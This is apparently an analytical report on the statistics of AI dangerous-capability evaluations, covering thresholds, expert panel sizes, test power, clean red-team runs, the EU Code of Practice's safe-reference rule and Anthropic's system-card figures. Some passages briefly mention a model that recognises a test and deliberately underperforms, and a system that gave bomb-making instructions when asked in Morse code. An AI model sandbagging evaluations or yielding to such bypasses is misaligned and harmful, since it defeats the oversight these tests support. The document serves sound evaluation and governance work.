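Some researchers want developers to commit to numbers anyway. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Their thresholds often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition.

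Stelling and colleagues give two reasons for an explicit limit. Without one, the risk a company considers acceptable is implied only by its choice of safeguards, so outsiders have little to examine. With a stated limit, people can also see when the company later weakens its standards. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, which could let standards slip across the whole industry. A fixed number would not change with competitors' standards. Vaccaro and colleagues likewise want regulators to set uplift ratios that trigger a mandatory review.

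The case against numbers rests on the weak link between harmless proxy tasks and the real harm they stand in for. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that a proxy should explain more than 25% of the variance in performance on similar tasks. At that threshold, knowing the proxy result would still leave about 87% of the original spread in the real outcome. In their appendix, they recommend a minimum correlation of only 0.25, which would leave 97%. In their worked example, a proxy has an 88% chance of meeting this lower standard, but they made up the parameters for illustration.

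A threshold of 5 on such a proxy could correspond to very different amounts of real harm, and the number may look more scientific than it is. The threshold also gives developers a target, and a company that expects to land near it can choose an easier comparison group or a harder task without changing the threshold itself. Stelling and colleagues scored whether companies had made commitments, not how good those commitments were, so a precise but badly chosen limit could have raised a company's score.

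But vague wording doesn't avoid the problem of the weak link. A company that promises to act on "severe" risk still has to decide whether a particular test result counts, and must do so after seeing the result, with a release date approaching. The uncertainty is a better reason to set a stricter number than to set none. Stelling and colleagues recommend adding a safety margin to thresholds, and the EU's Code of Practice for AI developers calls for one too.

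If a model crosses a threshold on a poorly validated proxy, that is a good reason to run a more realistic and more expensive test. A result below the threshold is weak evidence that the model is safe. If developers publish the threat scenario, the assumed success rate without the model and the cost ratio along with the threshold, critics can challenge each of them separately. Developers can then correct the threshold for the next model without reconsidering their conclusion about the last one.

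## How many questions, attempts and experts does a verdict need?

Once evaluators have fixed a tolerance and an error rate, they can calculate how large the test must be. In the running example, the equivalence test with a tolerance of 10 points was inconclusive. Half of the variance in the gap comes from the 200 questions and half from the choice of experts, so asking the model more questions would reduce only the first half.

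### What twelve experts can and cannot show

With *n* questions for the model and *m* experts, the square of the combined uncertainty is

u² = 2,464/*n* + 144/*m*.

The 2,464 is 44 × 56, the product of the percentages of right and wrong answers, and the 144 is the square of the 12-point standard deviation between experts. As *n* grows, the first term approaches zero and *u* falls towards √(144/12), or 3.46 points. Even with unlimited questions, the 90% interval for the gap therefore extends 1.645 × 3.46, or 5.7 points, to either side. An equivalence test with a tolerance of 5 points could never pass with this panel, even if the model scored exactly the experts' average.

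With a tolerance of 10 points and an observed gap of 6, the interval can extend at most 4 points to either side. So *u* can be at most 4/1.645, or 2.43 points, and *u*² at most 5.91. A test of 1,000 questions contributes 2.46 to *u*², so the experts can contribute at most 3.45, which requires 144/3.45, or 42 experts.

| Questions for the model | Experts needed |
|---|---|
| 500 | 147 |
| 1,000 | 42 |
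| 2,000 | 31 |
| 5,000 | 27 |
| Unlimited | 25 |

With fewer than 417 questions, no number of experts would be enough.

At the example's starting point, adding a thirteenth expert reduces *u*² by as much as adding 16 questions. If the model has already answered 1,000 questions, the thirteenth expert reduces it by as much as about 600 more questions would. Beyond about 2,700 questions, no number of extra questions can reduce *u*² as much as one more expert. The combination of 1,000 questions and 42 experts is cheapest if an expert costs about as much as 33 questions.

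Evaluators can save money by using more experts and giving each one fewer questions. If the experts in the example each answered 200 questions, most of the 12-point spread reflects real differences between them, which longer tests don't reduce. Fifty-two experts who answer 50 questions each give about the same precision as 42 who answer 200 each, and evaluators pay for 2,600 answers instead of 8,400.

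All these numbers depend on the 12-point standard deviation, which was estimated from twelve people. If experts' abilities follow a bell curve, the 95% interval for the true value runs from about 8.5 to 20 points. With 1,000 questions, the number of experts needed could therefore be anywhere from about 20 to 120. A sensible plan is to recruit experts in stages and re-estimate the standard deviation after each stage, without looking at the gap between the experts and the model.

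Running the model repeatedly on the same questions soon adds little. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) describes a way to choose the number of runs. The evaluator runs the model ten times on 100 questions, then compares the variance between repeated answers to the same question with the variance of the average scores. Once the first variance, divided by the number of runs, is much smaller than the second, more runs bring little benefit. In the running example, three runs would bring most of the benefit of ten.

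### The chance of reaching a verdict

The plan with 1,000 questions and 42 experts has a catch. It passes a model whose *observed* gap is 6 points, but if the *true* gap is 6, the observed gap will be larger about half the time and the model will fail. The chance that a test reaches the verdict it was designed to reach, when that verdict is correct, is its *power*. For a test that the gap is below the tolerance *T*, when the true gap is *g*, the power is

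Φ((*T* − *g*)/*u* − 1.645).

With a true gap of 6 points and a tolerance of 10, 80% power requires a combined uncertainty of at most 1.6 points, which would take about 2,000 questions and 107 experts. A model level with the experts passes more easily, but the size of the expert panel still limits power. With twelve experts and unlimited questions, such a model passes the equivalence test 79% of the time and the one-sided test 89% of the time.

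Evaluators can publish a test's chance of passing before they see any results. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026), a set of preregistered studies around a language model tuned for longevity, did so for a margin test. If there was truly no difference, the test had a 52% chance of passing, or 19% after an adjustment to its error rate. Readers who know these figures won't mistake a failure to pass for evidence of a difference.

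An underpowered equivalence test mostly delays harmless models, while an underpowered test for a *difference* gives false reassurance. In the invented uplift trial with 50 novices in each group, suppose the model truly doubles the success rate from 8% to 16%. The trial would find a significant effect only about a quarter of the time, and the rest of the time its result would be falsely reassuring. Raising the power to 80% would take about 260 novices in each group.

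Detecting smaller effects requires far larger trials. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026), a study of models' tendency to flatter users, calculated that it needed 796 observations per condition for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 57%. That was feasible because the observations were model responses, but an uplift trial would need about 1,600 people to detect the same difference. Most uplift trials can therefore at best rule out large effects.

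### When the model never succeeds

Evaluators often want to claim that a model can't do something at all. They let it attempt a task many times, it fails every time, and they report that the capability is absent. What this shows depends on the number of attempts. If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, independently of the others, the chance that it fails *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To rule out *p* at 95% confidence, that chance must be no more than 5%, so

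*n* ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(1 − *p*).

If a model's success rate on a task is 5%, it takes 59 independent attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. If the rate is 1%, it takes 299. Twenty straight failures are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success rate as high as 14%.

If the threshold itself is uncertain, for instance because it comes from a small group of novices, the evaluator should test against the lower end of its range. Suppose the threshold lies between 1% and 5%. After 59 failures in a row, the evaluator can rule out a success rate of 5%, but a model with a success rate of 1% would also pass this test 55% of the time, even if the true threshold were 1%. Testing against 1% takes 299 attempts, but it keeps the chance of clearing a model at the threshold at or below 5% wherever in the range the threshold lies.

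Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, treat such claims as a one-sided test of whether the success rate is below a safety threshold. They derive exact tests, which work with small samples and allow for some successes. The standard binomial calculation gives these requirements at 95% confidence:

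| Successes allowed | Attempts to rule out 5% | Attempts to rule out 1% | Chance of passing if the true rate is a fifth of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 473 | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 628 | 87% |

Requiring zero successes keeps the test short but fails almost half of the models whose success rate is well below the threshold. The evaluator has to choose a row in advance. If an evaluator plans 59 attempts, sees one success and then extends the test to 93, the chance of clearing a model right at the 5% threshold rises from 5% to 7.5%.

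Informal testing routinely breaks this rule. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues point out that people who audit generative AI often examine only 10 to 50 cases and decide along the way what to test next and when to stop. Ordinary significance tests assume a plan fixed beforehand, so Zhou and colleagues propose a separate testing framework for these audits.

Evaluators can also plan to stop early. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi use the *sequential probability ratio test*, which updates the evidence after every attempt. They report that it gives the same guarantees with up to 40% fewer attempts on average when the capability is absent.

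Suppose the evaluator compares a success rate of 1% with the threshold of 5%, and clears the model once the results are 20 times as probable under the lower rate. Each failure multiplies this ratio by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04, and each success divides it by five. A model at the threshold has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching a ratio of 20, so the evaluator can check after every attempt without raising the error rate. A model that never succeeds is cleared after 73 attempts, 41% fewer than the 124 in the table's last row. Each success adds about 39 attempts, so a model with a true rate of 1% needs about 120 on average, which is almost no saving.

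Sequential methods also exist for ordinary scores. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) uses results from earlier models to choose which questions to ask a new one, and maintains a *confidence sequence*, a running interval that stays valid whenever the evaluator stops. This could reduce the testing needed on the model's side of a comparison, but not the number of experts.

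Testing several capabilities raises the chance of a mistake. If a model is right at the threshold on ten capabilities, ten separate tests at the 5% level have a 40% chance of wrongly ruling out at least one. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi consider two corrections. The Bonferroni correction divides the error rate by the number of capabilities, so ruling out a 1% success rate on each of ten takes 528 straight failures instead of 299. The Simes correction is less strict when several tests give strong results. Neither is necessary if the developer's only decision is whether to release the model, and release requires passing every test. A model over the threshold on any capability would have to pass the test for that capability, which happens at most 5% of the time.

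Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tests to published data and concluded that several widely cited reports that a model lacks a capability are statistically underpowered. They judged each report against a threshold inferred from its accompanying policy claims. Few policies state a success rate, so a developer could dispute the threshold. The developer would then have to state which rate it meant to rule out, and readers could check whether it made enough attempts.

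### What a clean run of 520 prompts is worth

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how much a red-teaming result should change someone's mind. *Red-teaming* means trying to make a model produce harmful output. AdvBench, a widely used set of red-teaming prompts, contains 520. Suppose a model produces no harmful output on any of them. The probability of this result is 59% if the model's true harm rate is 0.1%, and 77% if the rate is 0.05%. The *likelihood ratio*, the first probability divided by the second, is 0.77, and a ratio of 1 would mean no evidence at all. An evaluator who thought the two rates equally likely would lower the probability of the higher one only from 50% to 44%.

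Part of the reason is that the two rates are so close. But even a model with a harm rate of 0.1% is still 0.59 times as likely to produce a clean run as a model that never produces harmful output. The same 520 prompts are informative for more common harms, since a clean run is about 14 times as probable at a rate of 0.5% as at 1%. Kaur argues that people who dismiss safety benchmarks altogether are also wrong.

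The number of prompts needed grows in proportion to the rarity of the harm. Kaur finds that distinguishing a harm rate from half that rate takes 915 clean prompts if the higher rate is 1%, 9,204 if it is 0.1%, and 92,097 if it is 0.01%. These figures assume that a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm and that the two rates are equally likely beforehand.

Comparing two models' harm rates takes more prompts than putting a limit on one model's rate. Kaur calculates that an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 1% to 0.5% requires about 3,679 prompts per model, whereas 299 prompts with no harmful response are enough to rule out a rate of 1%. A developer may therefore have enough prompts to show that a new model's harm rate is below 1%, but too few to show that it is lower than the old model's.

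These calculations assume that the trials are approximately independent, but many benchmark prompts are paraphrases of one another. The usual correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of prompts in a family and *ρ* is the correlation between their results. With families of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the 520 prompts are equivalent to about 274 independent ones. Kaur regards this correction as a rough guide for zero-event results and recommends modelling the dependence directly. Under a beta-binomial model with the same correlation, 30 families of ten prompts would produce no events about 12% of the time if the true rate were 1%, compared with 5% for 300 independent prompts.

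Evaluators also have to say whether they are counting prompts or responses. In its 2023 model card for Claude 2, Anthropic reported that four of 328 prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, and Kaur notes that the share of harmful responses, which is what users encounter, can't be calculated from the published figures.

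### Better tests instead of longer ones

The number of trials matters less if each one better distinguishes acceptable models from unsafe ones. Kaur imagines a campaign in which an expert spends hours adapting prompts to the model's answers. If such a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, a failed campaign is nine times as likely with an acceptable model as with an unsafe one. Getting the same evidence would take about 4,400 fixed prompts if the harm rate were 0.1% for unsafe models and 0.05% for acceptable ones.

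A failed campaign can be weak evidence that a model is acceptable, even if such campaigns usually succeed against unsafe models. If they also succeed against 85% of acceptable models, five failed campaigns provide less evidence than one failed campaign of a type that better distinguishes unsafe models from acceptable ones. Kaur counts a whole campaign as one trial, however many prompts it contains, because each prompt depends on the answers before it. An independent repeat has to start over with a different operator or random seed.

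Kaur made up these percentages to show the structure, and real ones would be hard to obtain. To measure how often a campaign succeeds against a capable model, the evaluator needs a *positive control*, a model already known to have the capability. That measurement also needs enough trials. If the campaign succeeds in all ten trials on the control, its true success rate could still be as low as 74%. The success rate against acceptable models is even harder to measure, because the evaluator would need to know that those models are acceptable. If a model recognises the test and underperforms, the campaign would also discriminate less well than it appeared to on the control.

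### Attempts by evaluators and by attackers

Whether a 1% success rate is low enough depends on how many times an attacker can try. An attacker who makes 299 independent attempts with a model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 95% chance of at least one success. To be 95% confident that an attacker's chance of at least one success is below 5%, the evaluator has to make about 58 times as many attempts as the attacker and see them all fail. For an attacker with ten attempts, that means 584 failures in a row. Repetition would help attackers less if they can't recognise a success or if each attempt takes weeks of laboratory work.

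When a computer can grade the answers, evaluators can collect a very large number of attempts. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) drew between 16,384 and 32,768 answers per mathematics problem from each model, because a success rate well below one in *n* will probably produce no successes in *n* attempts. With no successes in 16,384 independent attempts, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is about 0.02%, far lower than any laboratory trial with novices could establish.

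A low rate on one task doesn't imply a low rate on others without further assumptions. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, ICML 2026) studies when tests on some tasks can support a guarantee about the whole family of tasks. For models tested in several environments, it finds that the number of tests needed depends on a statistical measure of how much the environments differ.

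The same problem arises with how questions are asked. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes a system that consistently gave bomb-making instructions to people who asked in Morse code, which became known only after the system's release. Ten thousand refusals in plain English would have put a tight limit only on the success rate of plain-English requests. The document concludes that tests can't yet rule out a given harmful capability, and *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) likewise argues that evaluations can't establish upper bounds on what a model can do.

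A 95% upper limit on a model's success rate, calculated from repeated failures, holds only for the prompts, tools and tasks that the evaluator used. Improvements to the software around a model could make it dangerous after release, so *Safety Cases* (2024) recommends that developers who rely on a model's inability to do harm show a large margin of safety. If better tools might make a model five times as likely to succeed, an evaluator who wants to keep the rate below 5% should rule out a rate of 1% or more today, which takes 299 straight failures instead of 59.

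## When is a new model close enough to one already judged acceptable?

Recruiting 42 experts or running an uplift trial with hundreds of novices is too slow and expensive to repeat for every new version of a model. If a developer has already judged an earlier model acceptable, it can use that model as the reference and test only whether the new one is more capable, a shortcut the Frontier Model Forum describes.

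An earlier model is also a statistically convenient reference because it can answer the same questions as the new model, with the same tools and as often as the evaluator likes. But the comparison doesn't measure how dangerous either model is. The evaluator is relying on the earlier verdict, so if that was wrong, the verdict on the new model probably is too.

### The rule in the EU's Code of Practice

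The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce *systemic risks*, which include help with biological weapons and large-scale cyberattacks. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives the code's publication date as 10 July 2025 and lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter.

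Appendix 2 of that chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, contains the rule for comparing a new model with an old one. It applies to one systemic risk at a time, so a model can be a valid reference for biological weapons but not for cyberattacks. To be a *safe reference model*, the old model has to meet three conditions:

1. It was on the market before the chapter's publication, or it has completed the Code's full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the EU's AI Office has received the report.
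2. The developer has sufficient visibility into the model's design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards.
3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

Models that nobody has assessed under the Code can meet the first condition. OpenAI's o3, which outscored 94% of the virologists in SecureBio's test, was on the market by then, so whether it qualifies for biological risks depends on the other two conditions, and mainly on what counts as "reasonable grounds".

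The second condition makes it hard to use a competitor's model as the reference. Samwald and colleagues presume that a developer has sufficient visibility into its own models and into any other model for which it has everything needed for a full assessment, including the parameters. A developer that can only send questions to a competitor's model would have to show in some other way that it knows enough about it.

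The new model then counts as *similarly safe or safer* if it meets three further conditions. The developer must not foresee any materially different way for it to cause the harm. Its scores on relevant lightweight benchmarks must all be no higher than the reference model's, "within a negligible margin of error". There must also be no known difference between the models, or other reasonable grounds, to suggest a material increase in risk.

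A developer whose model qualifies doesn't have to commission independent external evaluations of it for that risk. This can save several weeks, since Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's plain-language *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the developer also doesn't have to publish summaries of its safety framework and model report, and it may not have to give outside evaluators free access to the new model after release if those evaluators can use an equally safe model instead.

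The reference model can later lose its status, for example if someone discovers a way to get dangerous help from it. The developer then has six months to find another safe reference model or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped. Appendix 2 doesn't require the developer to withdraw the newer model in the meantime. However, a separate measure in the Code requires corrective action, which can include withdrawal, if the newer model's own risks become unacceptable.

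### A margin of error and a safety margin

Appendix 2 also requires developers to allow for uncertainty, including measurement error, with "a sufficiently wide safety margin". It gives no number for this margin or for the "negligible" margin of error. The two can conflict, because a margin of error allows a new model to score slightly above the reference, while a safety margin requires it to score below the reference in case the measurement is wrong.

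Suppose an old model scores 44% on a benchmark. The table shows the highest score a new model could get and still pass, if the developer uses a margin of 1.645 standard uncertainties of the difference. These margins are for independent errors, and can be much smaller if both models answer the same questions. The last column subtracts the margin from a tolerance of 5 points.

| Questions | Error excuses a higher score | Error requires a lower score | 5-point tolerance minus a safety margin |
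|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 60% | 28% | 33% |
| 200 | 52% | 36% | 41% |
| 2,000 | 47% | 41% | 46% |

With 200 questions, a new model that scores 47% easily passes on the lenient reading, but on the strict reading a new model fails even if it scores the same as the old one.

Like the E_n rule, the lenient reading is easier to pass with a worse test. The word "negligible" limits this problem. The 8-point margin in the second row is hardly negligible, so one could argue that 200 questions are too few to use the exception.

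Under the strict reading, a new model would have a good chance of passing only if it were clearly *less* capable than the old one, and few developers release models like that.

Another sentence in the appendix effectively permits a tolerance, because it lets developers disregard minor increases in capability that result in no material increase in the risk. A developer could decide in advance that an increase of up to 5 points would not matter, and then subtract a safety margin for measurement error from that allowance. The resulting rule is the non-inferiority test. As the test becomes more precise, the highest passing score rises towards 49%. The developer still has to justify the 5 points with a threat scenario.

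This reading also fits how the Commission's lawyers approach the Code. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report the Commission published in October about a different commitment, considers a provision's ordinary meaning, surrounding text and purpose. The ordinary meaning of "negligible" rules out a wide allowance for noise, and the surrounding text requires a safety margin. As for purpose, Samwald and colleagues ask readers to interpret every measure in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risks. A rule that rewards short tests is hard to reconcile with that aim.

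The AI Office could settle this. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it may issue guidance on concepts in the Code and will review the Code at least every two years. If the two years run from publication, the first review is due by July 2027. Until the AI Office sets the numbers, two developers with identical results could reach opposite conclusions and both claim to have followed the Code.

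### Ten benchmarks at once

The choice of margin matters more because the new model must meet the condition on all benchmarks. If two models are equally capable, the new one has about a 50% chance of scoring no higher than the old one on a single benchmark. On ten independent benchmarks, the chance that it scores no higher on any is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. Taken literally, the rule would reject almost every model that is as capable as its reference.

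Allowing the new model to score up to *k* standard errors of the difference higher on each benchmark raises the chance that an equally capable model passes all ten to Φ(*k*)¹⁰. But it also makes a model that has become more dangerous in one respect more likely to pass. The last column of the table shows the chance of passing for a model whose true score is two standard errors higher on one benchmark and unchanged on the other nine. With 200 questions per benchmark, two standard errors are about 10 points.

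| Allowance on each benchmark | Equally capable model passes all ten | Model that is better on one passes all ten |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | below 0.01% |
| One standard error | 18% | 3% |
| Two standard errors | 79% | 41% |
| 2.57 standard errors | 95% | 68% |

A developer who sets the criterion so that equally capable models pass 95% of the time would also pass about two-thirds of models with a 10-point jump on one benchmark. That jump may be the only change that matters if the benchmark tests virology.

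These figures assume that the errors on different benchmarks are independent. A shared error, such as a better prompt for one of the two models, would shift all ten differences in the same direction. If shared errors made up half of the variance in each difference, an equally capable model would pass without any allowance 1 time in 11, instead of 1 time in 1,000. The literal rule would still be too strict, because it would reject such a model 10 times in 11.

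Averaging the ten scores would reduce the noise, but a 10-point jump in virology would raise the average by only one point. Requiring that *all* scores be no higher prevents this dilution, but it also gives developers a reason to run fewer benchmarks. With three instead of ten, an equally capable model passes the literal rule 12.5% of the time. Since the Code lets developers decide which benchmarks are relevant, they should settle the list before testing.

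More questions help without these side effects. With a tolerance of 5 points and a safety margin of 1.645 standard uncertainties, an equally capable model would practically never pass all ten benchmarks if each had 200 questions, but it would pass 53% of the time with 2,000 questions each and more than 99% of the time with 5,000. A model that is 5 points or more above the reference on any benchmark has at most a 5% chance of passing, regardless of the number of questions. Comparing the models question by question would reduce the number of questions needed.

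However, there may not be five thousand questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, since the VCT has only 322. For the most specialised dangers, the lightweight comparison may be too noisy, and developers may need the full assessment.

Adding more questions also doesn't remove two biases that can make the new model look safer than it is. The developer may have put less effort into eliciting the new model's abilities than the old model's, or the old model may have seen some of the answers in training, which raises the reference score. A benchmark that has become too easy has a similar effect. If the old model scores 98%, the new one can't beat it by more than 2 percentage points, however much more capable it is. Samwald and colleagues require benchmarks that are "at least state-of-the-art", which arguably excludes such a test.

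### How small steps add up

Suppose a developer fully assesses a model that scores 44% on a virology benchmark, and treats an increase of up to 2 points as minor. The next five models score 46%, 48%, 50%, 52% and 54%, and the developer compares each one with the model before it. Every model passes, although the fifth scores 10 points above the only one the developer fully assessed.

Better measurement doesn't prevent this. Suppose each comparison uses 5,000 fresh questions, a tolerance of 5 points and the safety margin described above. If each of the five models is truly 2 points better than the last, the chance that all five pass is 64%. If the developer compared the fifth model directly with the one originally judged acceptable, it would be 10 points better and would almost certainly fail.

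Whether the Code allows such a chain is unclear. A new model can become a reference by completing the full risk assessment, but the appendix doesn't say explicitly whether a model has done so if it skipped some parts because of its similarity to an older one. On a strict reading it hasn't, because the appendix calls these "exempted and/or reduced parts" of the full process. Every comparison would then have to go back to a model that went through the whole assessment or was on the market before July 2025. On a looser reading, a model that skipped parts can still serve as a reference for the next one.

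Developers can avoid the problem by comparing each new model with the last fully assessed one, as well as with its predecessor. The direct comparison is also more precise than adding up the steps between the two models. If every step uses fresh questions, the sum of five steps has √5, or about 2.2, times the uncertainty of a single comparison. The developer has to keep the last fully assessed model runnable and, whenever a benchmark becomes too easy, test that model on the replacement benchmark.

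Another option is to limit the total change since the last full assessment. If the limit were 5 points, the third model in the example, at 50%, would need a new full assessment. The limit should cover all changes that affect the risk, including changes in the tools users can connect to the model. A sixth model that scores no higher than the fifth could still be more dangerous if it can operate laboratory software.

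### When the reference is whatever already exists

Some comparisons use a reference that nobody has judged acceptable. AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, grades AI systems by comparing their rate of harmful responses with that of a reference system. A lower rate is better. AILuminate also propagates its grader's error into the grade.

In an invented example, 2% of the reference system's responses are harmful, compared with 4% of the new system's. An automated grader catches 80% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. The measured rates are therefore 2.6% for the reference and 4.2% for the new system. The true ratio is 2, but the measured ratio is 1.6 because false alarms add about one percentage point to both rates. False alarms like these make two systems look more alike than they are.

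The evaluator can correct for it if people have checked a sample of the grader's decisions. With *s* for the share of harmful responses that the grader catches and *f* for the share of harmless ones that it flags, the corrected rate is

(reported rate − *f*)/(*s* − *f*).

But *s* and *f* are estimates. If *f* could be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.5%, the corrected ratio could be anywhere from about 1.8 to 2.5, even with unlimited responses from both systems. If the boundary between two grades is at twice the reference rate, the result doesn't determine the grade.

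Other comparisons use the whole range of existing models as the reference. Meta's May 2026 report on its Code World Model uses such a baseline. The usual claim is that a new model adds little to what people can already get elsewhere, so its *marginal risk* is small.

A baseline of several models is easier to stay below than a single reference. Suppose five existing models and a new one are equally capable, and each answers its own sample of questions. The new model has a 50% chance of scoring no higher than a particular one of the five, but an 83% chance of scoring no higher than the best of them. Its chance of passing ten independent benchmarks rises from 0.1% with a single reference to 16% with all five. Some of this increase only offsets the strictness of the literal rule, which almost always fails an equally capable model when there is a single reference. But if each score has a standard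 uncertainty of 3.5 points, the highest of the five scores will on average be about 4 points above the models' true ability, so a new model that is truly 4 points better would still score no higher than the best existing one about half the time.

The baseline can also combine abilities that no existing model has together. If one model is the best at virology and another is the best at planning long projects, a new model that matches each of them in its strongest area passes on every benchmark, even though no earlier model had both abilities. The Code avoids this by comparing a single version of the new model with a single version of the reference.

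### For and against judging marginal risk

The case for judging marginal risk is that it measures what a release would change. Suppose 8% of novices succeed at a dangerous task with only the internet, 24% with existing models and 25% with a new one. If the existing models stay available, withholding the new one would prevent one success for every 100 novices who try, but would also lose its benefits. A rule that attributes the full 17-point increase over the internet alone to the new model would exaggerate the effect of releasing it.

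That argument depends on the existing models staying available to the same people. A company can withdraw a model it hosts, monitor how people use it, or add safeguards. It can do none of this once people have downloaded a model's parameters. A downloadable model can therefore add a lot of risk even if it only matches the scores of a well-guarded one. A fair baseline would include only what an attacker could obtain with the safeguards in place.

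The argument also leaves out the cumulative effect of many developers using it. If ten developers in turn each add one percentage point, each release has a small marginal risk, but the success rate rises from 24% to 34%. Each release also becomes part of the baseline for the next, so the first company to release a dangerous model makes it easier for the others to justify theirs. The same drift can occur across one developer's successive models, but here no single company can stop it by comparing its new models with a fixed older one.

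EU officials have been wary of a related argument, found in the marginal-risk clauses of some developers' safety frameworks. These clauses cover cases where a company might advance its own models' capabilities because a competitor has deployed a potentially unsafe system. At a July 2026 meeting with signatories of the Code, the AI Office said companies should use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*, a German trade-press report, adds that the AI Office set strict requirements for evidence and procedure. These clauses are separate from Appendix 2, which would not accept a competitor's unsafe system as a reference because it requires that there be no reasonable grounds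 for thinking the reference's risks unacceptable.

A further objection, a practical one, is that developers choose their own baselines. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, a report by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, finds biological risk evaluations hard to compare across companies because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. It also finds that evaluations have concentrated on standard releases and less consistently covered settings such as trusted access programmes, which may materially change a model's biological risks. Comparing the public versions of two models wouldn't reveal such a change.

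Suppose two developers each test a new model, and both models score 50% on a virology benchmark. One developer compares its new model with its previous one, which scored 44%, and reports an increase of 6 percentage points. The other compares its new model with the best model on the market, which scored 52%, and reports no increase. A regulator who sees only these conclusions can't tell that the two new models got the same score. To make the conclusions comparable, developers would have to publish the new model's score, the name and version of the reference model, and the reference model's score on the same questions with the same tools.

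Marginal comparisons are safest when used to decide how much testing a new model needs. If the model is no more capable than a fully assessed predecessor, the developer would learn little from repeating every expensive test. Such comparisons are a much weaker reason to release a model that has crossed a fixed danger threshold, because the existence of another model above the threshold doesn't make either of them acceptable. A developer can set a fixed limit on the risk it will accept and use comparisons with earlier models to decide when it has to measure that risk again.

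## How do developers' published reports compare scores with references?

When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes a *system card*, a report on how it tested the model and what it concluded. Three cards from 2026 show how Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reaches its decisions about biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 appeared in February. In April, Anthropic published one for the more capable Claude Mythos Preview. The third, which Anthropic published in June, covers Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, a version of the same model with extra safeguards for general release. (Newer models have cards of their own, as Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* shows.)

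The April and June cards use two capability levels. A model at the lower level, CB-1, can significantly help people with basic technical training produce known weapons. The higher level, CB-2, concerns new weapons that could do far more damage. The Opus 4.6 card has similar levels under older names.

### References and thresholds

| Test | Reference | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Experts' average; number of experts not given | 22.1% | Opus 4.6 48.3%, Mythos Preview 57.4%, Mythos 5 56%: all above |
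| Long virology task 1 | No human reference | 0.80 | 0.79, 0.81 and 0.77: only Mythos Preview above |
| Long virology task 2 | No human reference | 0.80 | 0.90, 0.94 and 0.91: all above |
| Getting past DNA-order screening | No human reference | All ten test cases | Not reached by any; Mythos 5 managed two |
| Questions on unusual biology | PhD biologists' average of 14% on some of the questions; number not given | None | Opus 4.6 60.3%: treated as a weak signal |
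| Red-teaming by experts | Ratings from 0 to 4 by over a dozen experts | CB-1: median of 2. CB-2: a third of experts give a 4 | Mythos Preview: median of 2, no 4s |
| Virology protocol trial | A fixed limit, plus an internet-only group of 6 | Fewer than 1.8 critical failures | Opus 4.6 6.6, Mythos Preview 4.3: not reached |
| Sequence prediction and design | 57 specialists | 75th percentile; best specialist | Mythos Preview above the first, below the second |

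The text of the cards gives no confidence interval for any of these results. That hardly matters for a lead as large as Mythos Preview's 35 points over the virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Even if only ten virologists took the test, the interval for the lead would run from 24 to 46 points. But earlier models had already passed this threshold, so another pass provides little new information.

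The missing interval matters more on the first long virology task. In the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic treats a score below 0.50 as ruling the capability out, a score above 0.80 as indicating it, and anything in between as requiring more testing. Opus 4.6's best score in five attempts was 0.79. Without knowing how much such scores vary between runs, readers can't tell whether 0.77, 0.79 and 0.81 reflect real differences between the three models.

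Anthropic attributes Mythos 5's score of 0.77 to its shorter answers, which often skip small steps that earn points. It doesn't regard the lower score as a real loss of ability, and it treats Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 anyway. Here Anthropic uses an explanation found after the test cautiously, but the same kind of explanation could also excuse a score just above a limit, so a developer should decide beforehand when it will accept one.

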